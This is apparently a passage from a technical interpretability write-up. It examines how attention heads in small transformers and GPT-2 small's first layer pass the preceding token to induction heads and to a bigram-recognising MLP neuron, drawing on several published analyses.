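In the first experiment on the keys, the only thing left intact was what head 0.0 wrote about the preceding token. Even its attention weights came from the unrelated text, so they could not reflect the tokens at hand. The keys still restored 79% of the difference. Later experiments allowed the keys more information:

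| What the induction heads' keys can use | Keys restricted | Keys, queries and values restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0.0, preceding token only, attention from unrelated text | 79% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, attention from unrelated text | 86% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens | 91% | 76% |
| The same, but head 0.0 and three other heads run normally | 97% | 91% |

The right-hand column is lower because the queries and values were also restricted. At 35%, the simple account of induction leaves out most of what this model's heads use, including information from several first-layer heads and from more than one position back.

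The left-hand column is more relevant to the previous-token head. Most of the benefit remained when the head's attention could not depend on the tokens, so this model relies mainly on attention by position. Running head 0.0 normally, together with three heads that attend to copies of the current token, raised the figure from 91% to 97%. Token-dependent attention may account for some of that gain, but the experiment changed all four heads at once and also lifted the limit on positions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from head 0.0.

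### Memorised sequences come first

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed a similar model through about 50,000 training steps. It has two attention layers with eight heads each, about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of diverse text. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so it splits many more words than GPT-2 does. An earlier study by Hoogland and co-authors had divided the training run into five stages:

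1. The model learns next-token bigram predictions.
2. It learns n-grams, which are runs of adjacent tokens, and skip n-grams, which have gaps. Wang and colleagues call both "multigrams".
3. Previous-token heads develop, between about step 6,500 and step 8,500.
4. Induction heads develop.
5. The model converges.

Wang and colleagues classified each head by its behaviour at the end of training. They called a head a previous-token head if it attends "strongly and systematically" to the preceding token, as heads 0.1 and 0.4 do. To find out where each head matters, they replaced its output with the output's average over the data and collected the 1,000 tokens from 100,000 text samples whose prediction worsened most. They then checked whether these tokens completed a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets, a skip n-gram or an n-gram. The other heads in the first layer are one that attends to the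 current token and five multigram heads.

Removing head 0.1 mainly hurt the prediction of proper nouns, while removing head 0.4 mainly hurt the prediction of dates and runs of spaces. This doesn't show that either head attends differently at those tokens. A head that copied every preceding token in the same way could produce the same result, because names and dates often recur within a text, and an induction head would use a previous-token head's output there.

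The timing of the removal effects fits this reading. For heads 0.1 and 0.4, the damage from removal increased in the fourth stage, when the induction heads formed. Copying the preceding token apparently improves the model's predictions much more once another component can use the copy.

Both heads initially had other roles. At step 8,500, removing them still mainly affected simple n-grams. Head 0.7 completed words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald" at that point, and only later helped with brackets. The prediction of some sequences also moved between layers. Early on, head 0.0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, head 1.0 did this, and head 0.0 predicted "ago" only where it finishes a word, as in "Santiago".

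Predicting the third token of a trigram from the first two requires the preceding token, just as detecting a pair does. So a model that has learned trigrams without a clean previous-token head must move the preceding token some other way, probably through skip-trigrams. If a head's QK circuit gives a high score to "San" whenever the current token is "Diego", the head will attend to "San" regardless of its position, including when it is the preceding token. Such a head works best for the pairs it has memorised, and would not particularly attend to "San" when the current token is "Thursday".

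This suggests that, at least for some pairs, heads in these models deliver previous-token information by familiarity before they deliver it by position. Both kinds of delivery would also exist at the end of training, since five of the eight first-layer heads are still multigram heads. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues inferred what the heads did early in training mostly from which tokens were affected when the heads were removed. They did not measure how much attention each head gave to the preceding token for frequent and rare pairs.

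The memorising heads also supply information to later components, such as head 1.5 in the second layer, which matches brackets. When Wang and colleagues removed the output of the first-layer multigram heads from the input of head 1.5 alone, its predictions for nested brackets got worse. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. A neuron in a similar position could also receive context from heads that a previous-token score would not identify.

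Three further training runs, identical except for the random starting point, gave similar results. Of the four models, two have a pair of previous-token heads and two have only one. The heads' index numbers differ from run to run. In some runs the third stage is missing, meaning that the model's overall complexity doesn't fall as it did in the first run, but previous-token heads still develop.

### What each weight matrix learns first

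Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived the start of this process mathematically in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. Their model also has only attention, with one attention pattern per layer instead of several heads. The score for attending to an earlier token is the sum of a token part, from a matrix $W$, and a position part, from a list $P$ with one number per distance. A pure previous-token head would have a large number in $P$ at distance one and no contribution from $W$.

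They express the early weights through three statistics of the training text. The bigram statistic $\bar{B}$ records how often one token directly follows another:

$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(e_i)\,P(e_j \mid e_i) - \frac{P(e_i)}{|V|} ,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and the last term centres each row on zero. The interchangeability statistic, $\bar{B}^\top \bar{B}$, is high for two tokens that tend to follow the same tokens, as "car" and "truck" do. The context statistic $\bar{\Phi}$ records how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text before another.

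After $s$ steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, the weights are approximately

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar{B}, \qquad V \approx \tbinom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar{\Phi}^\top \bar{B}^\top, \qquad W \approx c_s\eta^4\,\bar{Q}, \qquad P \approx c_s\eta^4\,\Delta ,$$

with $c_s = 3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}$. Here $W_O$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into predictions, and $V$ determines what attention writes. $\bar{Q}$ combines all three statistics into a score for each pair of tokens, and $\Delta$ does the same for each distance.

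If all weights start at zero, the output matrix changes at the first step, the value matrix at the second and the attention weights at the third. This is because changing what attention writes can't affect the loss until the output matrix uses it, and changing where attention goes has no effect while attention writes nothing. Once $s$ is large, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the leading term of $W_O$, quadruples that of $V$ and multiplies those of $W$ and $P$ by sixteen. This order agrees with the first stage in the model of Wang and colleagues, in which next-token bigram predictions come before anything that needs attention.

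If attention at "Diego" goes to "San", the early value matrix writes a mixture of tokens instead of an exact copy of "San". The usual successors of these tokens often have "San" somewhere earlier in the text. The mixture carries information about "San", but tokens that occur in similar contexts produce similar mixtures, so "San" would probably be hard to distinguish from "Los" using this output. The model would need further training to deliver a precise copy.

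The theory doesn't explain why n-grams come before previous-token heads. $W$ and $P$ grow at the same rate with the number of steps, so neither attention by token nor attention by position has a head start. Every layer also begins with the same leading terms, whereas a previous-token head arises only once the layers or heads differ. The proof covers only 19 steps of full-batch gradient descent for two layers, texts of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. Im and colleagues report experiments in which trained weights continue to resemble the formulas beyond the early phase, but they don't prove this.

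### From heads to neurons

These attention-only models establish that a head can write a recognisable copy of "San" at "Diego", and that heads in the next layer use it. They have no neurons, so they can't show what a neuron does with the preceding token. An induction head compares the copy with a query from elsewhere in the text, whereas a neuron would have to read it through input weights that might not align with the direction in which the head writes.

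Elhage and colleagues worked out how one could check this in a one-layer model with an MLP. For every token in the vocabulary, the weights alone give the direct-path term $d(b)$ of a neuron's pre-activation and the term $v(a)$ for each head. The researchers compare this to an image network, in which a neuron has separate weights for each neighbouring pixel. One could look for a neuron with a high $d$ for "Diego" and a high $v$ for "San" through a head that attends one position back.

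Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons at the time, except for those about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a model with twelve layers, these neurons would be in the first layer. They did not trace which heads supplied these neurons with the earlier words of a phrase.

Adding MLPs could also change the heads. In the model of Wang and colleagues, attention had to store the memorised sequences because there was nowhere else to put them. MLPs might take over much of that storage, and more of the early heads could then attend by position alone. The induction circuit still forms in small models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in these models as strong and causal, but rate their evidence that the heads account for most of it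 as only medium.

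## Inspecting GPT-2 small: which heads deliver the preceding token, and how early

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an MLP. Its cleanest previous-token head is in layer 4, whereas the attention-only models had their clean previous-token heads in the first layer. Only the heads in layer 0 can pass information from other tokens to the first MLP, and their attention is more spread out and depends more on which tokens are present.

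### Attention patterns

A head's previous-token score is the average attention weight it gives to the preceding position. One can compute the same average for every other distance, including zero, which is the current token. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the average is highest for the preceding token, so almost half of the heads are previous-token heads by this loose definition.

Few of them are sharp. To measure sharpness, take the second-highest average and divide it by the average for the preceding position. The ratio is near 0 if the head attends to the preceding position alone, and near 1 if some other distance gets almost as much attention. These are the eleven sharpest heads:

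| Layer | Heads, with the ratio in brackets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (0.47) |
| 2 | 2.2 (0.33), 2.4 (0.46) |
| 3 | 3.3 (0.33), 3.7 (0.50), 3.2 (0.52) |
| 4 | 4.11 (0.01) |
| 5 | 5.6 (0.18) |
| 6 | 6.8 (0.43) |
| 7 | 7.0 (0.45) |
| 8 | 8.7 (0.51) |

Only head 4.11 attends almost exclusively to the preceding token on nearly any text. Even heads 2.2 and 3.3 have visibly messy patterns. No layer 0 head appears in the list, which ends at 0.52, so none gives the preceding position even twice as much average attention as the next-highest position.

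### How the sharp heads find the preceding position

The sharp heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 do not find the preceding token by matching exact positions, such as the query at position 90 with the key at position 89. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and averaging these vectors in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring tokens the same position vector. A head that relied on exact matches would then no longer find the right token, but the attention patterns of these three heads hardly change. When asked to repeat the string "apple orange", the altered model still puts more than 99% probability on "apple" or a variant of it as the first word, and it switches to "orange" when the prompt reverses the order. Performance only starts to break down with groups of about 50 or 100.

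The missing information about order comes from the rule that tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier positions. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to everything before the current token, and their output changes gradually along the text. Running the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the residual stream's average over all positions isolates this signal. The remainder depends only on position and is nearly the same whichever token is repeated.

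Heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 use this signal indirectly. Near the current token, their attention scores rise from each position to the next. Later tokens would score even higher, but the model blocks attention to them. The heads also give low scores to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the preceding token gets the highest score. When the same token occurs twice in a row, this suppression also affects the preceding token, and the heads attend to it less.

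Head 4.11 works differently, because its scores peak at the preceding position itself. It apparently combines the outputs of several earlier heads, including 1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7. Two interventions support this. Stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts 4.11's pattern, even when the original position vectors are left intact. Averaging the position signal in groups of ten just before the head badly damages 2.2 but has little effect on 4.11, which suggests that 4.11 gets its information about neighbours in some other form.

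The model uses the output of head 4.11 for induction. In one prompt, GPT-2 sees several examples of repeated strings and then has to repeat "ninja turtle pirate". After the second "ninja", it gives "turtle" a probability of 99%. Redirecting 4.11's attention so that the head marks "pirate" as the word after "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raises "pirate" to 65% and lowers "turtle" to 26%. Without the doubling, the change is small, probably because the other previous-token heads still deliver the correct preceding token and 4.11 has to outweigh them.

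### What is left for the first MLP

A head can pass information only to neurons in its own layer and later ones. Head 1.0, the earliest on the list, comes one layer too late for the first MLP, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 come two and four layers too late. A neuron in the first MLP that responds to "San Diego" has to get "San" from the twelve heads of layer 0, none of which attends sharply to the preceding token.

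The layer 0 heads receive less information than later heads because no attention layer comes before them, so the gradual signal that heads 2.2 and 3.3 depend on doesn't exist yet.

Even so, their output contains information about the preceding token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) decomposes the output of each attention layer with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. For every head in GPT-2 small, its team inspected the ten features that the head contributes to most. In layers 0 to 3, these were mainly single-token and bigram features. Some of the bigram features in layer 0 respond to tokens that follow "S". The inspection also recovered 4.11 as a previous-token head, since all ten of its features fit that role.

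The team judged the features by reading examples, and a small sample of features can make a head look simpler than it is. They estimate that about 90% of the model's heads do at least two different things. Their method also starts from the heads' outputs, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. For first-layer heads, one can work out much of the explanation from the weights.

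### Position and content in the first layer

The input to layer 0 is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so an attention score there splits into a part for position and a part for content. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns this sum into a product. For a current token $b$, the attention weight on the token $t_j$ at position $j$ is then

$$A_j = \frac{\pi_j\, f_b(t_j)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, f_b(t_k)} .$$

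The factor $\pi_j$ is the head's positional pattern, the attention it would have if every token were the same. The factor $f_b(t_j)$ measures how strongly the head attends to $t_j$ when the current token is $b$, regardless of $t_j$'s position. This form treats the layer normalisation scale as constant, which is roughly true for the first layer, where it stays between 0.15 and 0.175. The positional pattern also varies slightly with the current token but keeps its general shape.

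By their positional patterns and content factors, the first-layer heads fall into these groups:

- Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 are local heads. They attend mainly to about the last five tokens, and their content factors vary strongly from token to token.
- Heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10 have a positional pattern that decays over about fifty tokens. Their content factors are fairly consistent across different current tokens, although 0.10 also favours copies of the current token.
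- Heads 0.1 and 0.5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. Head 0.1 finds nearby copies, while 0.5 finds them almost anywhere in the text.
- Head 0.11 has no clear role, though it behaves somewhat like the fifty-token heads.

Invented numbers show how much the width of the pattern matters. Suppose a local head's positional factor falls by a fifth with each step back, and a wide head's by a fiftieth, which gives them an effective reach of about five and fifty tokens. Suppose also that "San" has a content factor of 20 when the current token is "Diego", while every other token has a factor of 1. The attention weights are then:

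| Head | Ordinary token directly before | "San" directly before | "San" ten tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16% | 79% | 31% |
| Wide | 2% | 29% | 25% |

The wide head gives almost the same weight to "San" whether it stands directly before "Diego" or ten tokens earlier. A neuron that relied on this head would respond to "San" and "Diego" in the same sentence as well as to "San Diego". (The real local heads separate the two cases better than this example does, since they give little attention to anything more than about seven tokens back.)

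Even the local head gives an ordinary preceding token only 16% of its attention, less than the 20% it gives the current one. Position favours the most recent token, which in the first layer is the current token itself. The post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, which examines all twelve heads from their weights without running the model on text, describes the same arrangement in heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. These heads attend to the current token by default, and an earlier token gets more attention only if its content advantage outweighs the positional penalty for being further away. Heads such as 2.2 instead suppress the current token and attend to the preceding one, whatever it is.

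A local head's contribution to a neuron can also vary for the same bigram. The denominator in the formula is a sum over everything within reach. If the tokens were independent draws, its variance would be

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j \pi_j f_b(t_j)\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(f_b)\sum_j \pi_j^2 ,$$

and for attention spread evenly over $m$ tokens the last sum is $1/m$. With equally variable content factors, a head that covers five tokens has ten times the variance of one that covers fifty. So "San" may get a large weight before "Diego" in one sentence and a smaller one in another, where a different token nearby also fits. The theoretical constructions for pair detection work best with inputs of steady strength, and a local head of this kind doesn't provide them.

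### Six terms in a first-layer score

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, give a more exact account of the same layer that keeps the scaling of layer normalisation. They wanted to know how much of detokenization, the joining of several tokens into a word or name, one can explain without running the model. For a current token $b$ at position $i$ and an earlier token $a$ at position $j$, they write a head's score as

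$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{e_b W e_a^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{token–token}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{position–position}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W e_a^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{position–token}} + \underbrace{\frac{e_b W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{token–position}} + \underbrace{\frac{c\, e_a^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{token alone}} + \underbrace{\frac{c\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{position alone}} .$$

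Here $e$ stands for a token embedding and $p$ for a position vector. $W$ is the head's QK matrix, which includes the fixed parts of layer normalisation. The vector $c$ comes from the query bias, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides. The model divides the whole score by 8, the square root of the head dimension (64), before applying the softmax.

Only the token–token term depends on both tokens through $W$, so this term lets a head treat "San Diego" differently from "San Thursday". It measures an affinity between the current token and a possible earlier one, regardless of the distance between them. Apart from the effect of the divisors, the other five terms depend on at most one of the two tokens.

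To see which terms matter, Kamoda and colleagues left out one term at a time, recomputed the attention weights and measured how much they changed. For heads 0.1 and 0.7, leaving out the token–token term, the position–position term or either of the two terms from the bias changed the weights more than leaving out either of the two mixed terms.

### Which tokens have a high affinity

To find examples, Kamoda and colleagues collected words and names that GPT-2 splits into two tokens or that consist of two words. They fixed the second token and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary tokens by their affinity with it. For "iens", the end of "sapiens", heads 0.4 and 0.7 both rank " sap" first (the leading space marks the beginning of a word). Head 0.7 ranks "Al" second, as in "Aliens". For "tarian", head 0.4 ranks "Liber" first and " Liber" second.

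Names of people and places follow the same pattern. For "Jackson", one of their lists for head 0.7 has "Peter" first, "Jesse" second and "Michael" third, while a second list has "Michael" first, "Peter" second and "Jesse" fourth. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the names at the top are nearly the same. Other results for head 0.7 include:

| Current token | Earlier tokens with high affinity (rank) |
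|---|---|
| "yo" | "Tok" (1) |
| "Korea" | "North" (1), "South" (3) |
| "Einstein" | "Albert" (1) |
| "Obama" | "President" (2), "Michelle" (3) |
| "chloride" | "aluminum" (1), "copper" (3), "vinyl" (6), "sodium" (7), "platinum" (8) |
| "century" | "21" (1), "twentieth" (6) |

Each head has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so ranks this high are hard to attribute to chance. But the ranking within a family does not seem to follow frequency. Aluminum comes first and sodium only seventh, although "sodium chloride" is surely more common in web text than "aluminum chloride". The head appears to give high scores to a whole family of words that can precede "chloride", as expected, since its table of affinities has a matrix rank of at most 64.

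Two tokens can also have a high affinity without being adjacent. For "century", the top token is "21" in head 0.7 and "19" in head 0.3, but English text usually has "21st century" or "19th century", where the ordinal ending separates the two tokens. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* includes an example with "19" at position 88 and "century" at position 90. For such pairs, a head that attends over the last few tokens is more useful than one that attends only to the preceding token.

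Some of the examples also appear in other first-layer heads. In head 0.10, "potassium" ranks second and "sodium" third for "chloride". "Barack" ranks third for "Obama" in head 0.1 and fifth in head 0.5, although both heads mostly attend to copies of the current token.

The size of the affinities matters as well as their order. In a random sample of tokens, head 0.7's affinities range from −35 to 31, a span of about 8 units after division by 8. The example of pair-dependent attention in the theory section needed a difference of only about 3, so head 0.7 has more than enough range to give the preceding token a high weight for some current tokens and a low weight for others.

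### Comparing affinities with bigram counts

Kamoda and colleagues chose their examples because they illustrate detokenization, so the examples don't show how common such matches are. For a systematic test they compared the affinities with bigram counts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training text. The comparison works like this for each head:

1. Fix a current token, such as "Jackson", and compute the affinity of every token in the vocabulary with it.
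2. Choose a threshold and work out what share of all occurrences of "Jackson" in the corpus have a preceding token above it. This is the true positive rate. A frequent bigram counts more than a rare one.
3. Lower the threshold step by step and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong candidates above the threshold.
4. Measure the area under this curve, known as AUROC.
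5. Repeat this for every possible current token and take the average.

An AUROC of 1 means that the real predecessors always score higher than the other tokens, and random scores would give 0.5. Head 0.7 has the highest average, 0.88. The following table lists the results for all twelve heads, the width of their positional patterns, and the roles that *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* gives them.

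| Head | AUROC in Kamoda and colleagues | Positional pattern or main target | Role inferred from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.88 | last five tokens | completes words and names |
| 0.11 | 0.81 | unclear | unclear, perhaps context |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | about fifty tokens | completes foreign names and code |
| 0.0 | 0.73 | about fifty tokens | context |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | last five tokens | completes words and names |
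| 0.3 | 0.63 | last five tokens | completes words and names |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | about fifty tokens | same or similar tokens |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | about fifty tokens | context |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | about fifty tokens | context |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | nearby copies | same token |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | about fifty tokens | related but not too similar tokens |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | copies anywhere | same token |

The low values at the bottom make sense. Head 0.5 has its highest affinities for copies of the current token and for similar tokens, and similar tokens are rarely adjacent. Its affinities are therefore worse than random at predicting which token comes before another.

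### Near tokens and rare tokens

Affinity alone would let head 0.7 attend from "Diego" to any "San" in the text, but the position terms prevent this. The term for position alone rises almost linearly along the text, so later tokens always score higher than earlier ones. The position–position term oscillates but is also high for tokens near the current one. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms puts nearly all the weight on nearby positions, and the oscillation almost disappears.

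Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction against real attention weights at position 500 in texts from OpenWebText. For head 0.7, the average weights look much like those predicted from the two position terms alone. For head 0.1 they don't, because its strong affinity for the current token overrides the effect of position. These weights are averages, so the match for head 0.7 isn't evidence that its attention is the same for every token pair.

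The start of a text is an exception because the vector for the first position has an unusually large variance. Dividing by it pulls that position's negative score towards zero, above its neighbours' scores, so heads can give much of their attention to the first token early in a text. For the wide heads, this noticeably weakens the signal from other tokens over about the first fifty positions. Later in the text, the rising position term outweighs the effect in many heads, including 0.7.

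Head 0.7 also attends more to rare tokens than to common ones, whatever the current token is. Its token-alone term has a Spearman correlation of −0.68 with token frequency in OpenWebText, compared with −0.31 for head 0.1. A preference for rare tokens makes sense for a head that helps to complete names, because "Barack" before "Obama" is more informative than "and".

The effect complicates comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Since the default is for attention to stay on the current token, the amount that goes to the preceding token depends on the difference between two scores:

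$$\ln\frac{A_{i,i-1}}{A_{i,i}} = \frac{s_{i,i-1} - s_{i,i}}{8} .$$

The token-alone term appears in both scores. A rare first token raises the ratio, and a rare current token lowers it, even if the two tokens have never occurred together and have no special affinity. A difference in attention between a frequent bigram and a never-seen one may therefore come from the individual tokens rather than the pair. Applying the interaction contrast from the theory section to the logarithm above, with all four pairs at the same positions, leaves only the contrast of the four affinities, apart from small effects of the divisors.

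### Why the two rankings of heads disagree

The positional patterns identify heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 as the ones that supply bigram information. Head 0.7 also ranks first by affinity, but 0.11, 0.6 and 0.0 rank above 0.4 and 0.3. Neither ranking accounts for everything a neuron needs to detect a bigram.

AUROC does not account for the distance between tokens. Head 0.6 may have high affinities for the right partners, but it spreads its attention over some fifty tokens, so it barely distinguishes a partner directly before the current token from one in the previous sentence. According to *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, it has high affinities between parts of foreign and fictional names and between elements of computer code. A closing bracket can match an opening bracket many tokens earlier, which may be why this head has a flatter positional slope than heads 0.3, 0.4 and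 0.7.

AUROC also uses only the order of the affinities, not their size. A head whose affinities are all nearly equal could rank the right partners first and still attend to them barely more than to anything else. The average also gives every current token the same weight, whether it is a fragment like "iens" or a complete word with no particular partner. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 seem to have strong affinities for a limited set of current tokens, mostly word fragments. A head that ranks partners well for those tokens but has no useful ranking for the rest would get a middling average.

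The test could also inflate the scores of some heads, including 0.7. Common words such as "in" precede many different tokens, so a head with a high affinity for "in" from every current token would score well without matching any particular pair. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reports that head 0.7's token–token term for "in" averages 15.2 over all current tokens, though the bias terms more than cancel the head's general preferences of this kind. The correlation of −0.68 that Kamoda and colleagues found also shows that the token-alone term counts against common words. But they computed AUROC from the token–token term without the bias term that corrects it, so some of the 0.88 may reflect which words are common rather than which words belong together.

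The same problem may explain the AUROC of 0.81 for head 0.11, where the post found less interpretable structure than in any other head. Subtracting each earlier token's average affinity before computing AUROC would show how much of the score remains. The examples for head 0.7 would probably still hold after this correction, because not every current token has a high affinity for "Tok" or "Albert".

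The positional patterns, in turn, contain no information about which token pairs a head favours. They show that heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 can distinguish a neighbouring token from a distant one, but judged by position alone, the three would look interchangeable. Their affinities overlap a good deal, and a partner found by one head often has a high affinity in another, but each head is strongest in a different part of the vocabulary.

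The measures make head 0.7 the best candidate for supplying the first MLP with the preceding token, with 0.3 and 0.4 likely contributing. They also suggest that how much information the MLP receives about that token depends on the pair. If "San" has a higher affinity with "Diego" than with "Thursday", head 0.7 will write more about "San" at "Diego", all else being equal. In the later layers, a head like 4.11 attends to the preceding token whether or not the pair is familiar, so this dependence may well differ between the first MLP and those after layer 4.

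### From attention to neurons

These measurements don't involve neurons, so they don't rule out that head 0.7 attends to the right tokens but writes in directions that don't affect the first MLP's bigram neurons. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* examines what heads write without explaining the QK circuits, and Kamoda and colleagues examine the QK circuits but not the heads' outputs.

The calculation can be extended to neurons for the wide heads, because their denominators are steady enough to replace with constants. Each token then makes a fixed contribution to a neuron's pre-activation, and the heads together deliver a decaying average of these contributions over about fifty tokens. This identifies neurons that respond to a type of text, such as neuron 0.1710 for religious writing and neuron 0.300 for British rather than American contexts. For neuron 0.1710, the predicted activity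 roughly follows the real activity, with errors of about ±0.5 at individual tokens. The prediction needs a control text to set the constants, so even for these heads it can't be made from the weights alone.

The shortcut fails for the local heads because their denominators change every few words. Their affinity for a particular pair can still be computed from the weights, but not how large it must be before a neuron treats the pair as known. Kamoda and colleagues point to a related gap. Joining tokens makes sense for "Liber" and "tarian" but not for a word that is already a single token, so something must turn the process off, and they have not found what does this. Part of the explanation could be that the heads attend to the current token by default, so a head with no suitable earlier token nearby adds little about earlier tokens. Testing that requires real inputs and a specific neuron,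 such as 0.2946, which responds to known bigrams.

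## Tracing one neuron in GPT-2 small that responds to known bigrams

In 2025, Alex Gibson traced the whole route from an attention head to a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The blog post on this work, *localising recognition*, has two versions at the same address, one from April 2025 and a later rewrite. Both describe the same neuron and head, but they differ in the method used to find the neuron, the filter applied to token pairs and the pairs listed.

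Researchers had found features in larger models that are active on the last token of a known entity. Starting from this finding, Gibson wanted to learn which components of a model compute such a signal, and whether one could then use them to read a list of known bigrams directly from the weights.

### Selecting the neuron

Gibson started with ten word pairs. The known ones were "George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate" and "Air Force", and the unknown ones were "Shark car", "Hot cat", "Arctic vine", "Time swing" and "Bottle Loop". Gibson used three pairs of each kind for the selection and held out two of each. He searched for neurons with an activation above 0.0 on every known pair and below 0.05 on every unknown pair, and found only one, neuron 0.2946 in the first layer.

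The April version is less strict, presenting neuron 0.2946 as one of several that are active on known names. It gives the neuron's typical activation as about 2.0 on known bigrams and very little on unknown ones. In a comment under that version, Gibson recalls looking at fewer than five examples and also checking the neuron on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows which texts activate each neuron most.

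Ten pairs is a small sample for picking one neuron out of 3,072. If every neuron were active on a random fifth of all inputs, the chance of a neuron passing on the six selection pairs would be $0.2^3 \times 0.8^3$, or about 0.4%, so around 13 neurons would pass by luck. With all ten pairs, the expected number falls to about 0.3, so the held-out pairs make a chance match much less likely but don't rule it out.

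A bigger problem is that no second token appears in both groups. A neuron that responded to "Bush", "dog", "Security", "estate" and "Force" regardless of the preceding token would also pass the test. Mixed pairs such as "Shark dog" and "George estate" would have revealed such a neuron and allowed an interaction contrast. Gibson accepts that the selection is loose and relies on a later check. If the neuron responds to known bigrams, its weights should make it possible to find many others that were not used to select it.

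### What head 0.7 adds to the neuron

The next step was to divide the neuron's pre-activation among the heads. The three local heads, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, are the natural candidates for recognising a bigram. *positional kernels of attention heads*, a March 2025 post, adds that their positional pattern has the same shape throughout the text, so they represent a short token sequence consistently wherever it occurs. Gibson counts the output of heads 0.1 and 0.5, which attend to copies of the current token, as part of the direct path. The analysis leaves out the remaining seven heads.

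If we also leave out heads 0.3 and 0.4, the part of the pre-activation that responds to known bigrams is approximately

$$r = D(b) + \sum_i A_i\, v(t_i) ,$$

where $D(b)$ combines the direct path for the current token $b$ with heads 0.1 and 0.5. The sum is the contribution of head 0.7, and $v(t)$ is again what a token would add at full attention.

In the rewrite, head 0.7 has the largest effect of the three local heads. It adds a clearly positive amount to the pre-activation on known pairs and a clearly negative amount on unknown ones. (The caption of the figure mentions ten inputs of each kind, while the text lists only five, so it isn't clear exactly which inputs the figure covers.)

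The attention patterns suggest why, since head 0.7 attends almost entirely to the preceding token on a known pair but spreads its attention over about five tokens on an unknown one. Both versions report this difference, which is the most direct observation so far of a head whose attention depends on how familiar a pair is.

An average over five tokens turns negative because filler words such as articles and prepositions have negative values of $v$, while tokens that often begin a known bigram have positive ones. The neuron gets the full positive amount if the head concentrates on "George", but filler words lower the total if the head spreads its attention over "George" and the words before it.

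The attribution doesn't fully separate this effect from a simpler one. "George", "Social" and "Air" may have higher values of $v$ than "Shark", "Arctic" and "Bottle", which would make the head contribute more on the known pairs even with fixed attention. The best comparison among the ten is between "hot dog" and "Hot cat". Their first tokens differ only in capitalization, and both probably have high values of $v$, since "hot dogs" and "Hot dogs" are both in the list of known bigrams that Gibson extracted in April. A difference in the head's contribution between these two pairs would be hard to explain without the change in attention.

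Heads 0.3 and 0.4 may also be more important than their contributions to this one neuron suggest. Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 have similar positional patterns and could divide the recognition of bigrams among them, whereas *positional kernels of attention heads* points out that two heads with very different patterns are unlikely to share a function in superposition. The head that matters most for neuron 0.2946 might matter less for another neuron in the same MLP.

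### The three-step algorithm

From these observations, Gibson proposes in the rewrite that the layer recognises a known bigram in three steps:

1. **Suffix check.** The direct path raises the pre-activation if the current token often ends a known bigram.
2. **Match.** Head 0.7 concentrates on the preceding token if the two tokens belong together, and otherwise spreads its attention.
3. **Prefix check.** The preceding token adds a positive amount through head 0.7 if it often begins a known bigram.

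The steps are parts of the same sum rather than consecutive operations, and the neuron activates when the total is high enough. For "San Diego", all three parts would be favourable. For "San Kong", both tokens are suitable but they don't match, so the attention should spread.

Because of its low rank, head 0.7's QK circuit can only approximate a table that gives every second token a high score for its real partners and equal scores for everything else. A perfect table would make the prefix check unnecessary, but with this approximation the check can still exclude wrong matches whose first token rarely begins a known bigram.

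If this account is right, a text made up entirely of typical first tokens should activate the neuron on unknown pairs. Suppose typical first tokens have $v = 2.0$, filler words have $v = -0.5$, and the head spreads its attention evenly over five tokens. With one typical first token and four filler words, the head's contribution is $0.2 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = 0$. If all five are typical first tokens, it is 2.0, the same as for a perfect match. Gibson describes this attack in the rewrite but does not report trying it. The same weakness might affect ordinary lists of names, which contain many first names and few filler words.

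### Extracting known bigrams from the weights

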